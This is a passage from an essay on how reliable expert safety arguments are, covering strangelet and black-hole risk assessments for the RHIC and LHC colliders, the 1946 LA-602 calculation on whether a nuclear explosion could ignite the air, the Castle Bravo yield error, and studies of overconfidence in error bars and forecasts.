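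Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dismissed black holes in a few lines. On a scale where 1 means gravity is as strong as the nuclear force, they put gravity's effects in a RHIC collision at 10⁻²² at most. For vacuum decay, they relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have collided throughout the universe's history. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk. Counting only collisions between gold nuclei weakens the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, because gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays.

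Most of the review dealt with strangelets, because that danger is specific to machines that collide heavy nuclei. A disaster would require four things: strange matter that was stable in bulk, small lumps of it that lasted long enough to matter, a negative charge on those lumps, and a way for the collider to make them. The panel thought each of these unlikely, especially the last. A strangelet is cold and dense, while a collision between gold nuclei is extremely hot, and the panel repeated the analogy that making one this way would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

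The physicists also estimated the odds of producing a dangerous strangelet. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron that stuck to a clump had made the clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark was thought to make it about five times rarer again. A dangerous strangelet might contain the equivalent of 20 protons and neutrons and 22 strange quarks. Starting from a pair of protons or neutrons, which forms about once per collision, this gives 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or about one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. Over RHIC's lifetime the chance would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This figure depends on the assumption that strangelets form in this way, and the chance that the assumption is wrong is surely far larger than 10⁻³⁵.

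### The Moon as a safety test

To avoid depending on theory alone, the panel looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its soil contains iron. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of collisions in an older Brookhaven machine, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

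Collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC in how fast the debris moves. At RHIC two beams meet head-on at equal speeds, so the debris can include objects almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, only one of the two nuclei is moving, so whatever they produce keeps moving forward, often at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet at that speed would probably break apart against the next nuclei it hit. The Moon could therefore have survived because its strangelets broke apart, while a slow one made at RHIC would stop in the laboratory wall and start to grow.

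Dar, De Rújula and Heinz pointed out this loophole in the CERN assessment, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). Jaffe and colleagues thought some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive on the Moon. To allow for breakage, they counted only one in a million, which reduces 10²⁸ useful collisions to 10²². If the chance of a strangelet per collision had been much above 10⁻²², the Moon would probably be gone. Multiplying 10⁻²² by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion, on the chance that RHIC would produce a strangelet.

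Dar and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which every strangelet made on the Moon breaks up, and looked for natural collisions more like those in a collider. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space. A slow strangelet made there would drift until a forming star swept it up, and it would then destroy the star in an explosion like a supernova. They calculated that an average star would contain about 10¹⁶*p* of these strangelets, where *p* is the chance that a collision produces a dangerous one. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. That limits *p* to 10⁻¹⁹, which makes the ten-year risk at RHIC less than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

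The limits varied enormously with the assumptions. The last column multiplies each one by the world's population at the time, about six billion.

| Natural collisions used as a stand-in for RHIC | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron on the Moon, at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
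| Iron on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | – |
| Heavy nuclei in space, if stars explode | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Heavy nuclei in space, if stars burn up slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

Jaffe and colleagues favoured the first row because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron was a fair substitute for gold. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they make the argument rely again on some of the theory that the astronomical evidence was meant to replace.

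### Kent's arithmetic

Adrian Kent, a quantum theorist at Cambridge, counts here as an outside specialist because he had no part in RHIC, though CERN helped to fund his work on the question. Kent (2000) played devil's advocate against both assessments in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

Kent's most damaging point concerned strangelets that decay. One that lasted a millionth of a second could stop in matter at RHIC and begin to grow. In space it would decay millions of years before it reached a star, so the supernova limit would not apply. Kent had raised this privately with the Brookhaven panel, and Wagner had also written to them about it. The panel thanked both men in its revised review. It thought such a strangelet contrived, but admitted that in the worst case "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

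Kent found other weak points in the argument. Gold collisions might make strangelets even if iron collisions do not, in which case the Moon's survival would not show that gold collisions are safe, however fast the strangelets move. Even a positively charged strangelet might be dangerous if someone reused a contaminated detector part on a spacecraft that ended up in the Sun, where the pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion between the strangelet and nearby nuclei.

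Kent's second criticism required no knowledge of strangelets. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the limits on the probability of catastrophe by the number of people who would die. The CERN theorists had called their limit "safe and stringent", but it allowed 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven panel's review had said that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel removed that phrase after Kent complained, and improved its limits tenfold.

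Kent later guessed at how such capable physicists had made this mistake. On the weakest assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, there would have been about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which looks overwhelmingly reassuring. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, there would have been only one such strangelet on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be 37%. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster but almost no evidence against a risk of one in 10,000. Using the usual 95% confidence standard would make all the lunar limits about three times weaker.

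The CERN group made a related error when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, the chance of a disaster over that period would be about 63%.

Kent then asked what level of risk would be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste called for keeping the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaling that to six billion deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations could lower it to 10⁻²². Alvaro De Rújula, of the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But governments routinely weigh risks by expected deaths, and De Rújula would have needed another way to set the limit.

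Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He stressed that an upper limit is not an estimate, so the true risk could be zero even when the evidence can only exclude risks above one in 100,000. The panel's main case had always rested on theory, but Kent showed that the numbers the public heard did not justify the confidence placed in them. As Kent understood it, the government had approved RHIC partly on the strength of the panel's first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the panel revised it. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

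Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, did not think the experiments were likely to cause a disaster. He was more troubled by how his colleagues talked about the problem. In a 2000 article called *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth?*, he complained that many of them cared more about the public-relations effect of what they said than about giving a fully objective account. Kent cites him on the long-term danger that people may stop believing scientists about any risk, and again when recommending that one team try to prove an experiment safe while another looks for flaws.

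### Black holes become possible

In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues dismissed the possibility of black holes and called strong gravitational effects at any foreseeable accelerator "a pipe dream". Their argument relied on gravity following the same law at tiny distances as it does between planets. Around that time, theorists were developing models in which space has extra, hidden dimensions and gravity becomes far stronger at short range. By 2001 several of them, including Steven Giddings, had calculated that in such models the LHC might make large numbers of black holes.

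CERN's first LHC safety report, in 2003, relied on *Hawking radiation*, which in theory makes small black holes evaporate almost instantly. Nobody has observed this, and a few theorists had questioned whether it always happens. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises the physicists for adopting a new safety argument each time theory undermined the old one, and calls the 1999 assurances "substantially mistaken". That verdict is too harsh if it means that their conclusion was wrong, because nobody has found evidence of the extra dimensions that the collider would need to make black holes. But their confidence depended on a theory that other physicists already questioned.

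In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if the evaporation theory was wrong and the black holes were stable. They did this even though they thought evaporation was close to certain. Quantum mechanics allows heavy objects to last only if a conservation law protects them, and no such law protects a black hole made from ordinary quarks.

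The speed problem came up again with black holes. Surrounding matter would slow a black hole that had an electric charge. The Earth could stop one of up to about 7 TeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and the Sun could stop much heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity, so one made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, whereas one made at the LHC might move slowly enough to stay. Critics including Wagner were already making this objection. Such a black hole would require peculiar physics, because some process would have to remove its charge without also making it evaporate, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed this.

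Physicists filled this gap in the argument by considering stars dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star packs more into a ball about 20 kilometres across. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, some would stop inside these stars and consume them. The result depends on how many dimensions space-time has.

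| Dimensions of space-time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Evidence from dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Possibly short | White dwarfs would last only a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs would be consumed quickly |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs would be consumed within about 80 million years |
| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars would be consumed within about 10 million years |

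Astronomers know of heavy white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, so any errors should mostly mean that the real safety margin is larger than they calculated. They also showed that the two parts of their argument cover overlapping ranges. If the extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If they affect it at distances above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed the dense stars.

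Magnetic fields complicate the argument because they deflect incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore chose white dwarfs with weak fields. All neutron stars have strong fields, so they considered neutron stars orbited by an ordinary star. Cosmic rays would hit the ordinary star, and any neutral black holes they made would cross to the neutron star unaffected by its field. The evidence at the time favoured protons as the most energetic cosmic rays, but Giddings and Mangano also allowed for mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes. This precaution was wise, because later measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina pointed towards heavier nuclei at the highest energies.

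*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official review, used this work. It confirmed the 2003 report's conclusions and found that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. Those data mattered because Dar and colleagues had calculated in 1999 that their supernova argument gave a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC than for RHIC. On their worst-case assumptions, the argument would limit the chance of a catastrophe at the LHC to only about one in 1,000 over ten years. Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, including Mangano. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN endorsed the review.

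### Does survival count as evidence?

Hut and Rees had argued that vacuum decay must be rare because it has not happened to us, but nobody could have observed it if it had. The Moon's survival has the same problem as evidence, to a lesser degree, because a Moon that suddenly turned into strange matter might release enough energy to kill everyone on Earth. Distant stars are better evidence because people would still be here to see them destroyed.

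In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the bias by using the date of the Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached their part of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Combining this limit with Jaffe and colleagues' finding that accelerators add little to what nature already does, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

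*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identifies what it calls a fundamental error in the argument. The argument works for a disaster such as vacuum decay, which can ruin a region of space before any planet forms there, but a disaster that strikes only existing planets is different. If intelligent life always takes about 4.5 billion years to evolve, every inhabited planet must have survived for the same length of time, whether it formed early or late, so its formation date does not show how often planets are destroyed. The last step also relies on the disputed assumptions about strangelets. The limit is therefore much stronger for vacuum decay than for the danger that had worried people most.

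### The critics and the courts

Wagner sued to stop RHIC and failed. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay the LHC. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. In August 2008 a group including Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for work on chaos theory, asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order, and the court refused. No court held a trial on the physics, so the rulings are not evidence about the risk.

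Rössler claimed that his reinterpretation of Einstein's theory showed that black holes do not evaporate and that one could consume the Earth within years. Hermann Nicolai, a German gravity specialist, replied that Rössler had misunderstood the theory. Even if Rössler had been right about evaporation, he would still have needed to explain why old white dwarfs exist.

Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, made a more serious objection in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He accepted Giddings and Mangano's technical results but questioned their starting assumptions. He described a black hole that would give off intense radiation as it absorbed matter, which could harm the area around CERN or the whole Earth without leaving any trace that astronomers would have noticed. He also proposed precautions for operating the collider. Giddings and Mangano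 replied the same month, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), that his scenario was inconsistent. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, they answered some but not all of his arguments.

A safety argument for one collider does not automatically cover the next, so physicists have since extended the analysis to a proposed 100 TeV machine, about seven times as powerful as the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) improved the estimate of how many black holes the Earth would capture and considered new ways they could form in nature. They ruled out stable charged black holes, but for neutral ones they again had to work through the cases by number of dimensions.

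Insiders and outside specialists found most of the real gaps. CERN's own theorists noticed the speed problem for strangelets, other theorists undermined the 1999 case against black holes, and Kent showed that the limits had been misused. Wagner deserves more credit than he usually gets, because his letter prompted the first review and he was one of two people who told the panel about decaying strangelets. But he was better at finding questions than at estimating probabilities. In a 2009 interview on the American comedy programme *The Daily Show*, he put the odds of disaster at one in two, reasoning that it would either happen or not.

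### What safe running can show

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010, and neither has caused a catastrophe. If our survival counts as ordinary evidence, it favours a negligible risk over Wagner's estimate of one in two by only 2 to 1, and over a risk of one in 10,000 by only 1.0001 to 1. Kent's complaint was about risks of that size and smaller, so the safe record tells us little about it. The record also can't show whether anyone's estimate of 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻³⁵ was well calibrated. Taken alone, 25 safe years would support only a 95% upper limit of about 11% on the yearly risk.

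Some of the feared disasters would not be visible yet. In the six-dimensional case, a trapped black hole would take at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so the evidence against it still comes from old white dwarfs.

The colliders' measurements are better evidence, because people could have survived to see different results. RHIC's data supported the theories of particle production that predict strangelets are very unlikely. Searches at the LHC have found no black holes, which rules out many of the models that predicted them.

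## How often are expert safety arguments themselves wrong?

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped analyse the danger from black holes at the LHC, once spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have made a mistake somewhere is vastly larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. A safety calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is right. The full probability has two parts:

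P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, A means the safety argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total risk is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the engineers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the engineers refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

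A hidden mistake could make the engineers' figure too high as well as too low. But if they estimate a risk of one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, while it could be much higher.

### How many arguments are flawed?

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested a rate of between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest errors, and journals leave many flawed papers in print, so Ord and colleagues thought one in 1,000 was an optimistic estimate of the failure rate.

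Ord and colleagues also divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and his theory was at fault because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. A calculation error lost NASA a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time, and from this they guessed that risk analysts might make a mistake in one simple calculation in 1,000. The CERN theorists' 1999 argument about strangelets took around 30 steps. Even if the chance of error at each step were one in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, compared with a calculated risk of at most two in a billion per year.

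Error rates in drug charts and medical papers are a poor guide to the error rate in a safety review that many physicists have checked. But in the engineers' example, the flaw rate would have to be a thousand times lower, at one in a million, before a possible flaw added as little to the total risk as the calculated risk does.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. The table varies only this number and keeps the other two from the example.

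| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Compared with the calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times higher |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million | Twice as high |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | The same |

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Critics found several gaps in the collider arguments, and physicists filled them without finding any danger. P(X|not A) is therefore roughly how likely a sensible person would consider the danger without the flawed argument. The formula shows how to combine judgments like this one, but they have to come from elsewhere, and people who disagreed about the danger before they read a safety report will disagree about this number too.

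Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought it put the burden of proof on CERN. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the chance of it killing 6.5 billion people would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be treated as the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

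One defence of the LHC safety case is that it had several layers, each meant to hold even if the one before it failed. Ord and colleagues praised this approach. If three independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. But arguments that share theories and authors are not fully independent, so multiplying their failure rates would repeat the mistake General Electric made with its reactor subsystems.

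Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the engineers' estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in 10 million.

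### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether it might destroy the world. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Hans Bethe, the project's leading expert on fusion, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Bethe said in a 1982 interview that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" (quoted in Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*).

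The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They reasoned that a fire in the air can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Electrons in very hot air radiate energy, and because air is transparent, most of that energy escapes. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react together, so they assumed that every collision caused a reaction.

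Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 to 1 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that reaching such a temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. At that size, another effect would drain energy from the electrons and stop the reaction.

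The three physicists still mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In October 1945 Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had extrapolated further from known facts for the first test.

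Many accounts of this episode give the odds as three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". In her account, three in a million was the limit Compton would accept, not the scientists' estimate, but in 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the estimate. Some AI researchers now want AI companies to calculate a similar figure for their systems.

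The number is weak evidence of the risk Compton would have accepted, and it doesn't show that anyone calculated the odds. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss but gives no probability. Buck had no scientific training, and Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. Many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place.

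Bethe's own statements became firmer over time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, Bethe (2020) added a separate argument: nuclear reactions around an atomic bomb would be less frequent than in stars, where they are extremely slow. In his 1976 reply to Dudley, he called ignition "simply impossible". He was right about nature, but Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, like any other probability, would have described how much the physicists of 1942 trusted their own reasoning. If they thought their argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk would have been one in 100,000, which is above that limit.

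Outsiders were less accurate about the physics than the people who built the bomb. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He thought the case for taking even the slightest risk was very weak, and feared the public would turn against science if it learned that the evidence was flimsy. Dudley made basic errors, but he asked for a new calculation with modern computers and may have helped bring one about. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that the sea could burn only if it contained 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as it does and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in it.

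### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos got a different calculation badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, it detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Ord and colleagues give a wider predicted range, 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was nearly twice the top of that range. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

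The usual explanation, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive sets out, is that the designers misjudged the bomb's lithium fuel. Lithium has two natural forms. The designers knew that lithium-6 produces tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, when a neutron hits it. They expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion could split lithium-7 and make more tritium. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a model that left something out.

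The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick, of Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. The laboratory's estimate of how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they and their colleagues simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very much to the yield. A Livermore scientist got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers had poor data on how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures, but they say the real reason may never be fully known.

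The detailed simulations are in an internal Los Alamos report, so outside specialists can't easily check them. They are still better evidence than a story people had repeated for decades. If lithium-7 had been the cause, the designers could have corrected one number and trusted the rest of their model. Without that explanation, nobody knows which part of the model failed.

The ignition problem was in one respect easier than predicting Bravo's yield. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could make pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. Bravo's designers needed an accurate estimate, so errors in either direction mattered. If the 1.6 to 1 margin in LA-602 had been based on best guesses instead of pessimistic ones, an error as large as Bravo's would have more than cancelled it.

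### How often the truth falls outside the error bars

Two famous calculations can't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember one for its frightening subject and the other for its failure. Physicists' measurements are a fairer sample, because physicists routinely publish error bounds and later measure the same quantity more precisely. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) reviewed the history of these measurements and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 16 kilometres per second higher, four times his stated margin.

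Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, extended the comparison to forecasts. He measured each error in standard deviations, the usual unit of stated uncertainty. If errors follow the normal bell curve, about 68% of true values fall within one standard deviation of the estimate and 99.7% within three. Forecasters usually gave only a low and a high figure, so he assumed they meant this range to contain the true value 68% of the time. The middle column of the table comes from the curves he fitted to the data.

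| Kind of estimate | True values at least three standard deviations away | Extreme errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal bell curve | 0.3% | None |
| Measurements in nuclear and particle physics | About 10% | Errors above 10 standard deviations |
| UN population projections for 1985, made in 1972 | About 32% | 31 of 164 countries |
| US government energy projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 | About 35% | 144 of 544 projections |

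The omitted energy projections were wrong by more than 100 standard deviations, usually because the forecasters had given extremely narrow ranges. With these projections included, the fitted curve implies that about four in five outcomes fell outside the stated range, compared with one in three under Shlyakhter's assumption. The forecasters never said how likely their ranges were to contain the actual outcome, so some may have intended only to illustrate two scenarios. Physicists' errors can't be explained this way, because their error bars have an agreed meaning.

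Experts did not become better calibrated as they learned more. The energy forecasts made in 1987 had somewhat smaller errors than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so large surprises were about as common. Successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives also got closer to the truth, but their errors stayed just as large relative to the stated uncertainty.

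Shlyakhter recommended widening new error bounds by a factor based on past errors in the same field. On his curves, a 95% range would have to be about twice as wide for physical measurements and four to five times as wide for population and energy forecasts. Rasmussen gave his estimate for core melts an uncertainty factor of five. Doubling that range on a logarithmic scale would have raised the factor to 25, close to the roughly 20 that the industry's reviewers proposed.

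### Are outsiders less overconfident?

People without special knowledge also give ranges that are too narrow. In a 1969 study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people, mostly students, for ranges that had a 50% chance of containing the right answer. Twice as many answers fell outside the ranges as inside, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog. The post also reproduces a graph from a similar test of engineers in the 1970s, in which seven prominent specialists predicted how high builders could raise an embankment on soft clay before it collapsed. None of their 50% ranges contained the right height. If the specialists had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would have happened in about one in 128 such tests.

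Specialist knowledge can still improve the estimate itself. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that in October 2005 psychologists asked public-health experts and technology experts how likely the H5N1 bird-flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The technology experts, outsiders to the subject, generally gave higher probabilities. The virus did not start spreading this way, which favours the public-health experts, but only slightly, because it was a single event.

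Outsiders have biases too. Ord and colleagues expect advocates of a technology to build models that make it look safe, and protesters to build models that make it look dangerous. But a generalist can help estimate one part of the formula, the chance that an argument is flawed, without knowing the technology well. That chance depends largely on how often similar arguments have failed, which people can look up. Judging how much risk remains if the argument is sound takes much more technical knowledge.

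The formula also applies to arguments that disaster is nearly certain. Suppose a campaigner's argument puts the chance of disaster at 99.9%, but has a one in five chance of being flawed. If the chance of disaster would be only 1% were the argument flawed, the total is about 80%. The formula changes moderate estimates much less. If an insider's argument gives a 5% chance of disaster, and the chance would be 10% if the argument were flawed, a one in five chance of a flaw raises the total only to 6%.

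## Does a wider set of cases change the picture?

Reactors, gene-splicing, colliders and atomic bombs are famous cases and may not be typical. Writers on technological danger have collected many other bad forecasts. Some list experts who dismissed a technology that later arrived, and others list people who predicted disasters that never happened.

### Two lists of bad forecasts

Toby Ord, who helped devise the formula for flawed safety arguments, uses three examples in *The Precipice* (2020) to show how wrong experts can be about new technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had already used the same three in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". By Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought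 of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and by the end of 1942 Fermi was running the first reactor. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with Ord's general conclusion but thinks the examples are weaker than they look. Many of his reasons come from Ord's footnotes. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon. We know of Wright's prediction only from his 1908 speech, so he may have embellished it. Even if he reported it accurately, he may only have been venting his frustration in 1901.

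Fermi's case changes most when examined closely. When someone asked him what he meant by "remote possibility", he said "ten percent". This one result is weak evidence about whether that was a good estimate, since it would favour a forecast of 50% over his by only 5 to 1. But most people who heard "remote possibility" would have imagined a much smaller number. One reader replied to Aird that a sound estimate expressed so badly misleads people about as much as a wrong one.

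Aird's more general criticism is that someone who searches the history of technology for experts' mistakes will find a few whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Examples found this way show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. One possible reply is that few technologies have mattered as much as flight and nuclear energy. If there have been about 100 such technologies, two bad surprises would already be a rate of 2%, which is too high to ignore if a mistake could be fatal. But all three men were predicting whether a technology would work, not how dangerous it would be, and an expert could be wrong about one and right about the other.

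The opposite list has the same flaw. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argues that doomsayers have a long record of being wrong. He cites four:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war.
- In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.
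- In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, who headed the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75% of animal species to be extinct by 2000.
- In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction.

Bailey picked these four forecasts because they failed, so they can't show how often warnings fail. Only Russell's was about a dangerous technology, and only his gave odds. It implies a 25% chance of survival, so the fact that we survived favours a forecast of 99% over his by about 4 to 1, or by less if the observation selection effect is real. The four forecasters weren't all outsiders either, since Campbell had spent his career in the oil business.

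A fairer test would use a long series of events, such as the Space Shuttle flights, and give safe outcomes as much weight as disasters.

### Who was right about the Space Shuttle?

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, after foam had damaged its wing during launch. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

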